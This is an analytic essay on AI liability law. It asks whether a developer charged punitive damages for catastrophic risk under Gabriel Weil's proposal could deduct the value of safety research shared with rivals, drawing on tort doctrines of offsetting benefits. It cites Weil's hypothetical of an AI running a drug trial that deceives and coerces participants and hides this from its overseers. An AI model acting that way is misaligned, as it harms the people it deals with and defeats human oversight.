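# Crediting an AI developer's safety work against the risk it creates

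## The charge for catastrophic risk and the deduction a developer might claim

A safety credit is a deduction from what an AI developer owes for catastrophic risk, granted because the developer also did work that reduced risk. The idea depends on a proposal, little known outside legal academia, that a developer should pay for making a catastrophe more likely, even if the catastrophe never happens. The attributed risk is the expected catastrophic harm that a court or other legal process assigns to one developer's conduct. A company billed for its attributed risk may well answer that it gave its safety research away, that its competitors' systems are safer as a result, and that the court should deduct this benefit from the bill.

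The relevant law is mostly tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, such as car accidents, assaults, medical malpractice and defective products. A defendant who loses normally pays compensatory damages, which are meant to put the injured person back where they were before the injury. A court can sometimes add punitive damages, which go beyond the harm the plaintiff suffered. In most cases the plaintiff has to prove negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For a few abnormally dangerous activities, liability is strict, meaning the defendant pays no matter how careful it was.

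The argument relies mainly on two ideas from economics. A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes AI risk as a negative externality because developers train and deploy systems that could hurt third parties. The textbook remedy is to make whoever generates the cost pay it. A public good is a benefit that people can enjoy without paying whoever produced it. Weil calls safety research a public good in *The limits of liability* (2024). Two companies can use the same technique without depleting it, and once it is public it is hard to keep anyone from using it, so markets produce too little safety research.

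A company that exposes strangers to risk by training a model can also make a rival's model safer by publishing a paper. A safety credit would count that benefit against the risk.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Ordinary damages fail for the largest harms because nobody could collect them. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil said that current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages, and human extinction would leave no plaintiffs or courts. Uninsurable risk is the risk of harm this large, though the exact threshold is unsettled. Weil's paper sets it at $1 trillion,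 but he told AXRP that he would start from a lower figure and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more insurance.

His answer, set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to charge developers for uninsurable risk after a near miss, when someone can still collect. A near miss is a harm small enough to compensate but caused in a way that suggests a catastrophe was possible. The people hurt would receive compensatory damages, plus punitive damages reflecting how much worse the harm could have been.

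Weil's standard illustration is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The system was plainly misaligned (it was pursuing something its operators did not want), and the operators could not have been confident beforehand that its failure would be so contained. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation, which is about half a per cent of the total award.

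The scheme can work without a stream of such disasters. If the rule is in force early enough, the expectation of paying changes developers' behaviour, and in principle a careful industry might never pay. But the scheme needs near misses to be likely, because a developer confident that its system would either work or fail catastrophically would have little to fear from this kind of suit. Weil concedes that other policies would have to cover that case.

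### The formula

Several people may be hurt by one system, and each may sue separately, so the proposal needs a rule for dividing the charge. Weil gives one in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post addressed to the people who might supply the numbers:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be too large to compensate in practice. It is the attributed risk in this scheme.
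- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, that is, how far precautions against this injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2.
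- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The first fraction divides N according to the size of each plaintiff's loss. The second moves money towards the injuries most closely tied to the catastrophic risk. A plaintiff whom a system deliberately deceived would get a larger share than one who lost the same amount through a formatting error, because working hard to prevent the deception would probably also have made a catastrophe less likely, whereas fixing the formatting error would not.

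Weil defines CT as expected harm, but then says that estimating it mostly means working out how much harm the system has actually done. The two figures differ when the near miss was unlikely. Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of compensable harm, so that the expected harm is $1 million. If CT is the expected figure, the plaintiffs together receive ten times N when the near miss occurs, and a developer deciding whether to deploy expects to pay N, as intended. If CT is the actual figure, the plaintiffs together receive N, and the developer expects to pay only a tenth of it. The drug-trial example uses the actual figure. The choice matters less for a safety credit, because on either reading a percentage cut in N cuts every award by the same percentage.

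N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of taking it, and another the probability that it would take it if capable. Multiplying these two probabilities by the size of the harm and adding up the results across routes gives a lower bound on N, because nobody will have thought of every route.

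The estimate is also the one a reasonable person would have made at the time of training or deployment, with the information the developer had or should have had. In the post, Weil says that evaluators can use a near miss to decide where to look but should not change their probabilities because of it, since nobody knew about it when the developer made its decision. He was slightly less strict on AXRP, where he accepted that the way a system failed can reveal what its makers should have known.

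Suppose a jury sets N at $1 billion, the expected harm from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. One plaintiff suffered a tenth of the compensable harm, and that injury is about as closely tied to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, so the elasticity ratio is 1. The punitive award is $1 billion × 1/10 × 1, or $100 million.

### Before or after the subtraction

The developer then presents evidence that it published a safety technique, that other companies adopted it, and that the expected catastrophic harm from their systems fell by $400 million as a result. If the court gives full credit, N falls to $600 million and the award to $60 million, so this plaintiff receives $40 million less. If the other injured people sue and the same formula applies to them, the developer saves the whole $400 million.

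The developer can argue for a deduction only through N. Its paper did not change the formula's other terms, which are the plaintiff's injury, the total compensable harm, and the connection between that harm and the catastrophic risk. The dispute is whether N means the expected harm before or after subtracting the good that the developer did elsewhere.

Weil's wording supports the larger figure. He defines N as harm "arising from the defendant's conduct", by which he means the tortious act of training or deployment, and publishing a paper is neither. The developer would have a better argument from the scheme's purpose, which is that companies should expect to pay damages "roughly equal to the amount of harm they expect to cause". A company that adds $1 billion of expected harm and removes $400 million might say with some plausibility that it expects to cause $600 million. But this stretches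 "cause" to cover everything the company does, when the plaintiff is suing over one thing it did. I think the main disagreement in the whole debate is over how much of a company's conduct the law should consider.

Safety work on the developer's own model raises no such dispute, because N already reflects it. An own-system safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from the developer's own model, such as a six-month delay while better tests become available, or a filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen. Under the formula, such measures lower the charge even if they do not reduce compensable harm. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil lists the kinds of work he hopes liability will encourage, including changes to a system's architecture, more investment in alignment research, and adversarial testing before release. This work lowers N to the extent that it makes the developer's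 own system less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Crediting safeguards that have already lowered N would count them twice. Suppose N would have been $1.4 billion without a safeguard and is $1 billion with it. The safeguard has already reduced the plaintiff's award from $140 million to $100 million. If the developer also claims the $400 million reduction as a safety credit, the award drops to $60 million, although the system it deployed still carried $1 billion of expected harm. Across all the plaintiffs, the developer would save $800 million for a $400 million reduction in expected harm. It would have reason to spend up to two dollars on safeguards for every dollar of harm avoided, and its total liability would still be less than the expected harm that remained.

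A safety spillover, by contrast, is a reduction in the risk from other developers' systems caused by work that one developer shared. N does not include this reduction, so a credit for it would not count the same benefit twice. Much safety work reduces both the developer's own risk and that of others. A tool for inspecting a model's internal workings might reduce the expected harm from its inventor's own system by $200 million and from other developers' systems by $400 million. The inventor could then argue for a credit only on the $400 million.

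A developer should not get a deduction for reducing a risk it would otherwise be charged for, even if the risk comes from another company's product. AXRP's host asked Weil about a chain in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells the result. Weil thought that an injured person might be able to sue all three. If so, the first company's N includes some of the risk from the third company's product, and any safeguard the first company passes down the chain already lowers its N. Crediting the safeguard separately would count the same reduction twice.

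N leaves out harmful effects on other companies as well as helpful ones, which seems to me the most awkward fact for a developer claiming the credit. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing Llama 4, a model whose parameters anyone can download. If terrorists modify it to build a bioweapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But suppose Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's system then hurts someone. Weil does not think Meta could plausibly be held liable for that, because the chain of causation is too long. A developer seeking credit for what its publications did at other companies is asking a court to follow a similar chain, but only when doing so saves the developer money. The court could agree, but it would need a reason to treat benefits differently from harms. The obvious reason is that sharing deserves encouragement,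 and Weil would encourage it through prizes and subsidies.

The spillover would also be harder to prove. Evaluators can test the defendant's model because the defendant is in court, but to estimate the spillover they would have to estimate the risk from models belonging to companies that are not in court, with and without the shared technique. If N is the harm that a reasonable person would have expected at deployment, then the spillover has to be what such a person would have expected on the same day, so a paper published after the near miss would be too late to count. And since the evaluations yield only a lower bound for N, subtracting a best guess of the spillover would bias the result in the developer's favour.

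### The legal position

Weil's proposal would require a change in existing American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a higher bar than ordinary negligence, and constitutional due process limits the size of those damages relative to the compensatory award. Weil told AXRP that he did not expect courts to make the change on their own. He thinks a state legislature is more likely to remove the malice requirement by statute, though he admits that legislatures almost never pass laws making it easier to sue.

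The idea was still at the stage of talks and articles in 2026. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a February event describes Weil outlining it as a framework, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites his paper, under a new title, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Legislative drafts have dealt with related problems. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make a model's developer liable when the system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have foreseen it. The stated aim of the model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is to make developers strictly liable "when they cause catastrophic harm", which is different from charging them for a catastrophe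 that did not happen.

Trout (2024) shares the concern behind the scheme but objects, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that it would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, that harms correlated with uninsurable risk may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the correlation would be ad hoc and vary widely. Trout also doubts that such a noisy signal would make developers more careful, since good lawyers might be a safer investment than good safeguards. On the problem of estimation, Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk rests, at least implicitly, on some estimate of its size, and that a jury looking at a system that has already failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. This seems right for N, but it helps much less with a spillover credit, because the failure of the defendant's system reveals very little about how safe its competitors' systems have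 become.

Some proposals in the literature resemble a safety credit but differ from it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) lists "reduced liability for responsible developers" as one benefit of a system of safety documentation, but this would reward a developer for managing and recording its own risks. Trout would charge developers a risk-based fee for each training run and put some of the revenue into safety research. Friedman wants developers to be jointly liable for catastrophes that one of them cannot pay for, partly so that they will share safety tools. Ramakrishnan may offer developers the most useful argument, since he defends negligence partly because it is more sensitive than rival liability rules to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. In a negligence case, however, those benefits would normally bear on whether the defendant acted unreasonably, whereas a safety credit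 would apply later, to the amount owed once liability is settled.

No published argument for crediting safety spillovers against attributed risk has been found, nor has a court ruling or statute that grants such a credit, although a full search of case law and statutes might still find one. A developer making the claim would have to argue by analogy from older disputes in which a defendant did both harm and good and asked the court to count both.

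## Benefits to the injured person and the unauthorised operation

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises American tort law in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), which courts often follow but do not have to. In one of its examples, a patient asks a surgeon to examine her ear but not to operate on it. The surgeon operates anyway. The operation is painful, but it prevents pain that she would have suffered later. If she sues, the court can consider the pain she avoided when it decides what the surgeon owes for the pain he caused.

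*Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) traces this example to *Maben v. Rankin*, a California case about psychiatric treatment, not ear surgery. Doris Maben testified that she was upset about her husband's infidelity but not mentally ill. Dr Rankin, a psychiatrist, had her taken to a psychiatric ward without her consent and gave her electroshock treatment. A jury awarded her $78,000 for false imprisonment and for assault and battery. The California Supreme Court reversed, in an opinion by Chief Justice Gibson (1961), because the trial judge had told the jury to require too much proof that her husband had consented in good faith. Gibson mentioned the value of any benefit to her only as guidance for a possible retrial, so the opinion does not settle whether the treatment had any value.

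Gibson cites a Minnesota case that fits the example better. A patient agreed to an operation on her right ear, but the surgeon operated on her left, skilfully and with some benefit to her. On a second appeal in *Mohr v. Williams*, Justice Lewis (1906) restated the court's earlier ruling that operating without her consent was a battery, and that the damages depended on how badly the surgeon had injured her, considering her illness, the benefit of the operation and his good faith. The benefit could therefore reduce the damages without excusing the surgeon. An old law review note, *Surgeon's Liability for Operation Without the Patient's Consent*, gives the general rule that a surgeon owes substantial damages even if the operation was a great success, because the wrong is invading the patient's body without permission.

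Section 920 of the Restatement generalises this into the offsetting-benefits rule. A court reduces the damages if the defendant's tortious conduct harmed the plaintiff and "in so doing" conferred a "special benefit" on the same interest of the same plaintiff, but only "to the extent that this is equitable". The defendant has to prove the benefit. An AI developer that invoked the rule for a safety spillover would have trouble with nearly every part of it.

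### The same tortious conduct

The benefit has to result from the tort, and it is not enough that the plaintiff would not have received it otherwise. In another of the Restatement's examples, one man knocks another down, and the victim misses a ship that later sinks with everyone on board. The attacker saved the victim's life but still pays full damages for the battery.

Lawyers disagree about why. Marks's *Symmetrical Use of Universal Damages Principles* relies on proximate cause, the doctrine that a defendant is not liable for every remote consequence of a wrong. Marks imagines the reverse case, in which the victim's injuries make him miss a safe voyage and he drowns on a later one. The attacker would probably not be liable for the drowning, so he should not get credit for the rescue either.

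This symmetry would hurt a developer. If the chain from Meta's open model through its rivals to an injury is too long for liability, as Weil thinks, a similar chain should be too long for credit. The developer can partly answer this, because some chains are shorter. A developer that publishes a safety technique wants competitors to adopt it and can foresee that they will, whereas the attacker had no idea that the ship would sink.

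Porat and Posner explain the result by probability, using the example of an accident that makes someone miss a plane that crashes. Such an accident could just as easily make someone miss a safe flight and board a doomed one, so it doesn't improve people's chances. They would deduct a benefit only if the wrong made it more likely. Shared safety research does improve people's chances. But under Weil's scheme the wrong is training or deploying a dangerous model, and the developer could usually have published the same research without deploying anything.

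The developer's best reply is that it needed the dangerous model to do the research. Suppose it found a way to detect deception by studying a model unusually good at deceiving people. If the court treats training that model as the tort, the research depended on the tort. The reply covers only research that required the model, and it fails if the tort was deployment, since the developer could have studied the model without releasing it. Trust law deals more fully with how closely two acts must be connected to count as one.

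### The same person and the same interest

Under section 920, only benefits to the plaintiff count, and other rules cover benefits to other people. A safety spillover benefits the plaintiff a little, because it makes everyone slightly less likely to die in a catastrophe. In Weil's drug trial, a hundred people are injured, each with $100,000 of compensatory damages. If the developer's published work reduced expected catastrophic harm by $400 million, the reduction, spread evenly over eight billion people, would be worth five cents to each of them. Even if the developer met every other requirement, it could deduct only five cents from each injured person's damages, or five dollars in all.

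The benefit must also go to the interest that the defendant harmed. The Restatement illustrates this with two cases of defamation. In one, a man falsely accuses a surgeon of belonging to a secret order. The surgeon loses income from his practice, but the publicity draws crowds to his lectures, and the court can deduct his lecture profits from his lost income. In the other, a man falsely accuses a seller of soft drinks of murder, and the publicity increases the seller's sales. If the seller claims no financial loss, the court ignores the extra sales, because he is suing over his reputation.

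Porat and Posner admit that in trespass cases it can be hard to tell whether the harm and the benefit affect the same interest. In one of their examples, someone who trespasses on a farm and digs a channel through it can point out that the channel drained the rest of the farm and made it more valuable. But in *Read v. Webster*, a 1921 Vermont case they also discuss, the defendant flooded the plaintiff's land, the water froze, and the plaintiff cut the ice and sold it. The court refused to deduct the plaintiff's profits from the damages.

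Courts justify the limit by saying that a wrongdoer should not be able to force a benefit on someone and then charge for it. Marks instead explains it by proximate cause, arguing that because a court holds the defendant liable for harm to the interests that the wrong put at risk, it should credit only benefits to those interests.

Wrongful birth cases are the hardest to reconcile with the limit. Typically a doctor botches a sterilisation, and the parents sue for the cost of raising a healthy child they had not planned to have. Many states do not allow the claim. Where courts do allow it, the defendant asks them to subtract the happiness the child brings. Happiness and money are different interests, so section 920 should rule this out, but Porat and Posner report that most courts make the deduction. Some presume that the happiness exceeds the whole cost of raising the child, so the parents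 recover none of that cost. The usual justification is that the financial and emotional effects are too closely related to separate. Other decisions stay within the limit. Bexis (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, quotes *Tomlinson v. Metro. Pediatrics* (2018), in which an Oregon court allowed a jury to set the emotional benefits of a child against the parents' emotional distress.

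Courts relax the same-interest limit in wrongful birth cases, where the birth of one child produces both the expense and the happiness. A developer might cite these cases in its favour, but deploying a model and publishing a paper are much easier to separate.

The same-interest limit may not be the developer's biggest problem, at least if the plaintiff suffered a physical injury. Bexis describes two Florida federal cases from 2013 about a Novartis drug given to cancer patients. In one, *Guenther*, the plaintiff took the drug to reduce the risk of bone fractures and sued for inadequate warning after it harmed her jaw and teeth. In both cases the judge refused to exclude evidence of the harm the patient would have suffered without the drug. Bexis argues that "health is health", so a benefit to one part of the body can offset harm to another. By the same reasoning, a lower risk of catastrophe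 could offset an injury in a drug trial, because it serves the injured person's interest in staying alive. But these were rulings about what evidence the jury could hear, and the *Guenther* judge said only that he could not be certain section 920 did not apply. Bexis found no other decisions on the point for prescription drugs or devices. The argument would fail for a plaintiff who had lost only money.

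Porat and Posner would abolish the same-interest limit. In their view, a defendant who causes a loss of 100 and a separate benefit of 80 has caused society a net loss of 20 and should generally pay 20. They would deduct social benefits but not merely private ones, where someone else loses an equal amount. If donors give $20 million to rebuild a synagogue that the defendant negligently burned down, the congregation gains only what the donors lose, so the court should deduct nothing. A lower risk of catastrophe is a social benefit, since nobody has to bear more risk for the plaintiff to bear less. Their theory therefore supports a safety credit more than section 920 does, but the developer would still have to show that its wrong made the benefit more likely. They also think courts are right to be generally reluctant to make deductions, partly because benefits are hard to measure.

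### Special and general benefits

Section 920 also requires the benefit to be "special". The plaintiffs in the second Novartis case, *Dopson-Troutt*, argued that merely delaying a medical risk did not qualify, and the judge replied that they had cited no authority on what the word meant. The law of takings, which governs compensation when the government takes private property, has developed the distinction between special and general benefits further. If the government takes part of someone's land, it can often subtract special benefits to the land the owner keeps from the compensation, but under the usual federal rule it cannot subtract general benefits that the whole community enjoys.

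The Environmental Protection Agency installed wells on private land in California to monitor contaminated groundwater. In *Hendler v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court allowed the government to deduct the benefits of its work to the owners' remaining land from what it owed for the wells. Those benefits were special because they improved that particular property. *Making Whole, Making Better, and Accommodating Resilience* (Encarnacion, 2024) describes a Maryland case with the opposite result, *Levi v. Schwartz* (1953). A construction project had damaged the plaintiff's land, and the defendants wanted the jury to consider the better streets, sewage and lighting that the project brought. The court refused because the project was going to provide these public benefits to the plaintiff anyway.

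A reduction in the worldwide risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, and the people injured in the drug trial get no more of it than anyone else. If a court deducted its value from their damages, they would be paying for something that everyone outside the trial received for free. It would be similarly unfair to make the owner of condemned land pay for a new road that his neighbours use without giving up any land.

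A developer could produce a special benefit by specifically protecting the people it injured. Suppose it gave a monitoring tool to the hospital treating them, and the tool stopped a second AI system from giving them the wrong drugs. Those patients would have received something valuable that the general public did not. But the developer would still have to show that the gift was connected to the tort.

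### Fairness to the plaintiff

A benefit that meets every other requirement still reduces damages only to the extent that this is equitable. The Restatement's commentary explains that the law aims to return injured people to the position they would have been in without the tort, and that a wrongdoer should not be able to force a benefit on them. Encarnacion gives the example of *Brown v. Colegio de Abogados* (2010), in which a bar association unlawfully made its members buy life insurance. The members sued to recover their premiums, and the association replied that they had received the coverage. The court refused to reduce the damages because the members had not wanted the coverage.

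Few people would object to safer AI systems, so a developer has less to fear from this objection than the bar association did. Its own conduct could be a bigger obstacle. According to a note by the law firm Severson, a California court refused to deduct a benefit because the defendant had committed intentional fraud, and courts can also consider whether the award would fully compensate the plaintiff. A developer that owes punitive damages under current law has usually acted maliciously or recklessly, so it is poorly placed to ask for equitable treatment. A developer that was merely careless, and owed punitive damages only because of Weil's proposal, would have a better case.

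### The new Restatement

The American Law Institute has now rewritten the rule in the remedies volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), which its members gave final approval in May 2026. The official text has not been published yet, but courts and lawyers can already cite the approved drafts as the institute's position. The Third Restatement will eventually supersede all of the Second, although a state whose courts have adopted section 920 can keep following that section.

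The replacement is section 9. Under the 2022 draft that Encarnacion quotes, a court should generally reduce damages by the amount of any benefit that the tort "causes or enables the plaintiff to receive" and that the plaintiff could not have received otherwise. The draft drops the word "special" and no longer expressly requires the harm and the benefit to affect the same interest. It also widens the exception, letting a court refuse a deduction that would be "inequitable or inappropriate". Members approved the section the following year in a later draft, so the final wording may differ.

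This helps the developer less than it first appears to, even though the rule's text now omits two of the hardest requirements and "enables" suits the argument that the company needed the dangerous model to do its safety research. The benefit must still go to the plaintiff, who gets five cents' worth of protection. The plaintiff must also have been unable to get that benefit without the tort, so research that the company could have done safely does not qualify.

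The broader exception could restore much of what the draft removed. Its commentary says that a court can refuse to deduct benefits to which the plaintiff was already entitled, and gives an example like *Levi*. It says a court can also refuse when a windfall should more appropriately go to the plaintiff, especially if the defendant was highly culpable. The case behind the last example is *United States v. House* (1986), in which a prisoner had killed another inmate and the government sought $1,303.61 for the autopsy, the funeral and related expenses. The court rejected the prisoner's argument that he had saved the government far more by sparing it the cost of feeding and housing his victim.

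### Punitive damages for public risk

The offsetting-benefits rule concerns compensatory damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* places it in section 9, in the chapter on compensatory damages, and covers punitive damages separately, in sections 39 to 41. The separation makes sense because the rule is meant to stop a plaintiff from ending up better off than if the tort had never happened, while punitive damages leave the plaintiff better off by design. In Weil's drug trial example, nearly all of each participant's award is unrelated to what the participant lost.

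The offsetting-benefits rule therefore does not govern these damages directly, but a developer could argue from it by analogy. The developer could say that if the punitive award measures risk to the public, the court should ask how the developer's conduct affected the public. The sum at stake is then the full $400 million, and several of the earlier objections no longer apply. The public both bears the risk and receives the benefit, and both concern the same interest in surviving a catastrophe. The benefit is general, but so is the harm. This argument is much stronger than the one the developer has under section 920 itself, and Porat and Posner's principle that damages should reflect net social loss supports it.

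Even under this analogy, the benefit must still result from the tort. The surgeon gets credit because the operation that hurt the patient also relieved her pain. If he had hurt her during an unauthorised operation and separately donated money to a pain clinic, section 920 would give him no credit for the donation, even if she later became a patient there. A developer that deploys a dangerous model and separately publishes a safety paper looks more like the surgeon who makes the donation. If the surgeon's case supplies a test for safety credits, the benefit must come from the act that created the charge and go to the interest that the charge measures.

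Some developers could pass this test. Suppose a company releases a model whose parameters anyone can download, and the release adds $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm because terrorists might modify the model. Outside researchers study the parameters and find a safety technique that removes $400 million of expected harm from other companies' systems. If they could not have found it using any other model, a court following the analogy would have good reason to charge the company for $600 million. A competitor that kept its equally dangerous model private and published the same technique would pay for the full $1 billion. A company that knew this in advance would have an incentive to tie its safety work to its riskiest releases.

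## Benefits to other people and the telephone company's safety device

On a stormy night in November 1935, a woman in Manchester, New Hampshire, was making a long-distance call when a power line snapped about a mile from her house. The line, which carried about 2,300 volts, fell across the wire supporting the telephone cable. Her receiver made an explosive noise and she fell to the floor. Her doctors diagnosed traumatic neurosis, and she lost sensation on her left side. The noise had frightened her so badly that she became ill, though she had not received an electric shock.

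Her lawsuit reached the state's supreme court, and Justice Page wrote the unanimous opinion in *Cooley v. Public Service Co* (1940). The jury had cleared the telephone company, and the appeal concerned the electric company, which owned the fallen line. The safety device was the electric company's circuit breaker, which automatically shut off the current once electricity from a broken line reached the ground. Porat and Posner mistakenly describe the case as one about a telephone company whose precautions caused the noise.

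The woman did not blame the company for the break, but she argued that it should have insulated the lines or hung an insulated wire basket above the telephone cable to catch them if they fell. Page thought that either precaution might get someone killed. A line caught partly in the basket could dangle four feet above the street. Because it was not touching the ground, the circuit breaker would not trip, and a passer-by could walk into a live wire. Insulation could have the same effect. He accepted that due care might have required one of these precautions if telephone users were the only people to consider. But illness from a noise in the receiver was very rare, while electrocution in the street was an obvious danger, so the company had not been negligent. He wrote that the law could not tolerate a theory of "be liable if you do and liable if you don't".

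The plaintiff lost because the judges counted in full the safety of people in the street, who were not parties to the case, when deciding whether the company had been careless. The judges never reached damages, so the case doesn't show how they would have calculated them. Porat and Posner think that if the court had found negligence, it would probably have given the company no credit for protecting those people.

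They illustrate the break with an example in which a robber threatens to take a wallet containing $20. A bystander tackles the robber and causes an injury worth $100. The bystander owes nothing if the tackle was reasonable, but he owes the full $100 if it was unreasonable, even though he saved the victim $20.

Because of this break, a small difference in risk can greatly change what the company owes. Suppose that leaving out the basket exposes telephone users to $500 of expected harm, and that the basket costs nothing. If leaving it out spares passers-by $510 of expected harm, the company is not negligent and owes nothing. If it spares them only $490, the company is negligent and must pay injured telephone users in full, an expected $500, even though leaving out the basket added only $10 of expected harm overall.

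Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, treats this as an exception to the usual practice, in which courts consider the same risks when they decide how careful someone should have been and when they set damages. The exception works against a developer asking for a safety credit, because the developer wants other people's safety to count in setting damages as well, after the court has already decided that the developer must pay.

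### The doctor's choice of treatment

*Offsetting risks* (Porat, 2007) makes the most direct argument for counting benefits to other people. Under its offsetting risks principle, damages would reflect the risk a wrong added minus the risk it removed.

Porat's main example is a doctor who can give a patient either of two equally useful treatments. Treatment A carries a one-in-ten chance of a 5,000 injury to the left arm, which is a risk of 500. Treatment B carries a one-in-ten chance of a 4,000 injury to the right arm, which is a risk of 400. The doctor negligently chooses A, and the patient suffers the left-arm injury. Courts today would award the patient 5,000, whereas Porat would award 1,000.

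If the doctor makes the same mistake with ten patients, one on average will suffer a harm of 5,000. If he had given them all Treatment B, one on average would have suffered a harm of 4,000. His mistakes therefore add 1,000 of harm in total. Only one patient has an injury to sue over, so awarding that patient 1,000 makes the doctor pay for the harm he added. In general, the award is the actual harm multiplied by the net risk and divided by the gross risk, which here is 5,000 × 100/500 = 1,000.

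Porat contrasts this with probabilistic recovery, which compares the patient's loss with what he could have expected to lose under the right treatment. Treatment B would have exposed him to an expected loss of 400, so the court would subtract 400 from 5,000 and award 4,600. The doctor would still pay far more than the harm he added, because he gets no credit for sparing the other nine patients an expected loss of 400 each. Subtracting their 3,600 as well would reduce the award to 1,000.

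Porat worries that doctors who pay five times too much will practise defensive medicine and spend too much on precautions, harming their patients. He developed the principle mainly for malpractice, where one patient often faces both risks, but he would extend it to risks removed from third parties or from society as a whole. That extension makes the principle relevant to safety spillovers.

The arithmetic is simpler for attributed risk, because N in Weil's formula is already an expected harm. Porat has to scale the award down because ordinary damages measure an injury that has happened, while the doctor removed only a chance of injury. If a developer's wrong added $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm and removed $400 million, a court applying Porat's principle could set N at $600 million.

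### A driver, a pedestrian and a passenger

Porat and Posner consider cases where an act harms one person and benefits another. In their example, a driver hits a pedestrian while rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital. The pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80, so society loses 20. No existing rule lets the driver deduct the passenger's gain.

The law could charge him only 20 in two ways. He could pay the pedestrian 20, and the law could let the pedestrian claim the other 80 from the passenger. Or he could pay the pedestrian 100 and recover 80 from the passenger through restitution, a claim for the value of a benefit that someone else received. Courts already use restitution this way for some misdirected payments. If a contractor's mistake causes a state to overpay a hospital, the contractor may have to compensate the state but can then recover the overpayment from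 the hospital.

Both methods become difficult when nobody can sue the beneficiaries. A safety spillover gives eight billion people about five cents' worth of protection each, so a right to sue them is worthless, whether it goes to a developer who pays in full or to a plaintiff who receives less. Porat and Posner say the choice then depends on whether it is worse to charge the wrongdoer too much or to pay the victim too little.

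The competitors that adopted the technique are easier to find. If Weil's rule applied to the whole industry, adopting the technique would lower their own attributed risk by $400 million, so they would have good reason to pay for it. A developer that gave it away passed up that payment. If a court also gave the developer a credit, the same reduction would lower the liability of both the developer and its competitors, and the industry's total liability would be $400 million less than the expected harm that remained. Counting the reduction twice may be justified, since one company had to publish the technique and others had to adopt it, and all of them need a reason to do so. But it weakens the claim that a credit merely makes the industry pay for the harm it causes.

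Several of Porat and Posner's conditions for an offset would also be hard for a developer to meet. One is that the wrong must have made the benefit more likely, as with benefits to the plaintiff. If ambulances are plentiful, the driver deserves no credit, because the passenger would have reached hospital anyway. A developer would be in a similar position if another laboratory was about to publish the same technique.

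Another condition concerns harm that remains after gains and losses appear to cancel. Suppose a chief executive falsely announces that his company has found gold, and its share price rises from 10 to 20. Investors who buy at 20 lose 10 per share when the truth comes out, which matches what the sellers gained. Porat and Posner argue that the fraud still harms society, because investors who expect executives to lie will pay less for shares, and honest companies will find it more expensive to raise money. When a court cannot measure this remaining harm, it may be wiser to allow no offset.

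They are also reluctant to deduct a benefit when the same conduct probably caused related harm for which nobody can recover damages. This is how they explain the case of the prisoner who killed another inmate. The government could recover the funeral costs but not the value of the victim's life, so deducting what it saved on his food and housing would have made an inadequate penalty even smaller.

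N leaves out the dangers that a developer creates at other companies. If a court deducted the developer's safety benefits to those companies, it would count only the developer's good effects on them.

### Credit only for those who cause harm

A further problem arises because people who injure nobody usually cannot charge for benefits they provide without being asked. Suppose the driver can take either of two equally fast routes to the hospital, each worth $80 to the passenger. One goes through a crowded area and creates $50 of expected harm to pedestrians, and the other creates none. If the driver can set the passenger's benefit against his liability, he expects to pay nothing on either route, so he has no financial reason to choose the safe one.

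Porat and Posner give a less urgent example about a wealthy woman who wants to build a park for her neighbours. Some would gain 100 from enjoying it, while others would suffer 100 from the noise. She could make the park quieter for slightly more money. If she can offset the enjoyment against the noise, she owes nothing either way, so she has no reason to spend the extra money.

The same thing could happen with a safety credit. A developer with $1 billion of attributed risk and a $400 million credit would save $600 million in liability by reducing its own risk to $400 million. It would then have no financial reason to spend even $1 million on a safeguard that eliminated the rest, because the credit already covers that amount. A university that published the same technique without deploying a model would receive nothing, because it has no liability to reduce.

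Porat and Posner consider three responses. The law could let people charge for benefits they provide without being asked, but then a painter could paint someone's house uninvited and send a bill. It could let the pedestrian recover money from the passenger, so that the passenger would tell the driver to take the safe route, though they find this rather complicated. Or it could refuse all offsets, which would make wrongdoers pay too much. As a compromise, they suggest allowing an offset only when the wrongdoer shows it is unlikely to distort behaviour, or else limiting its size.

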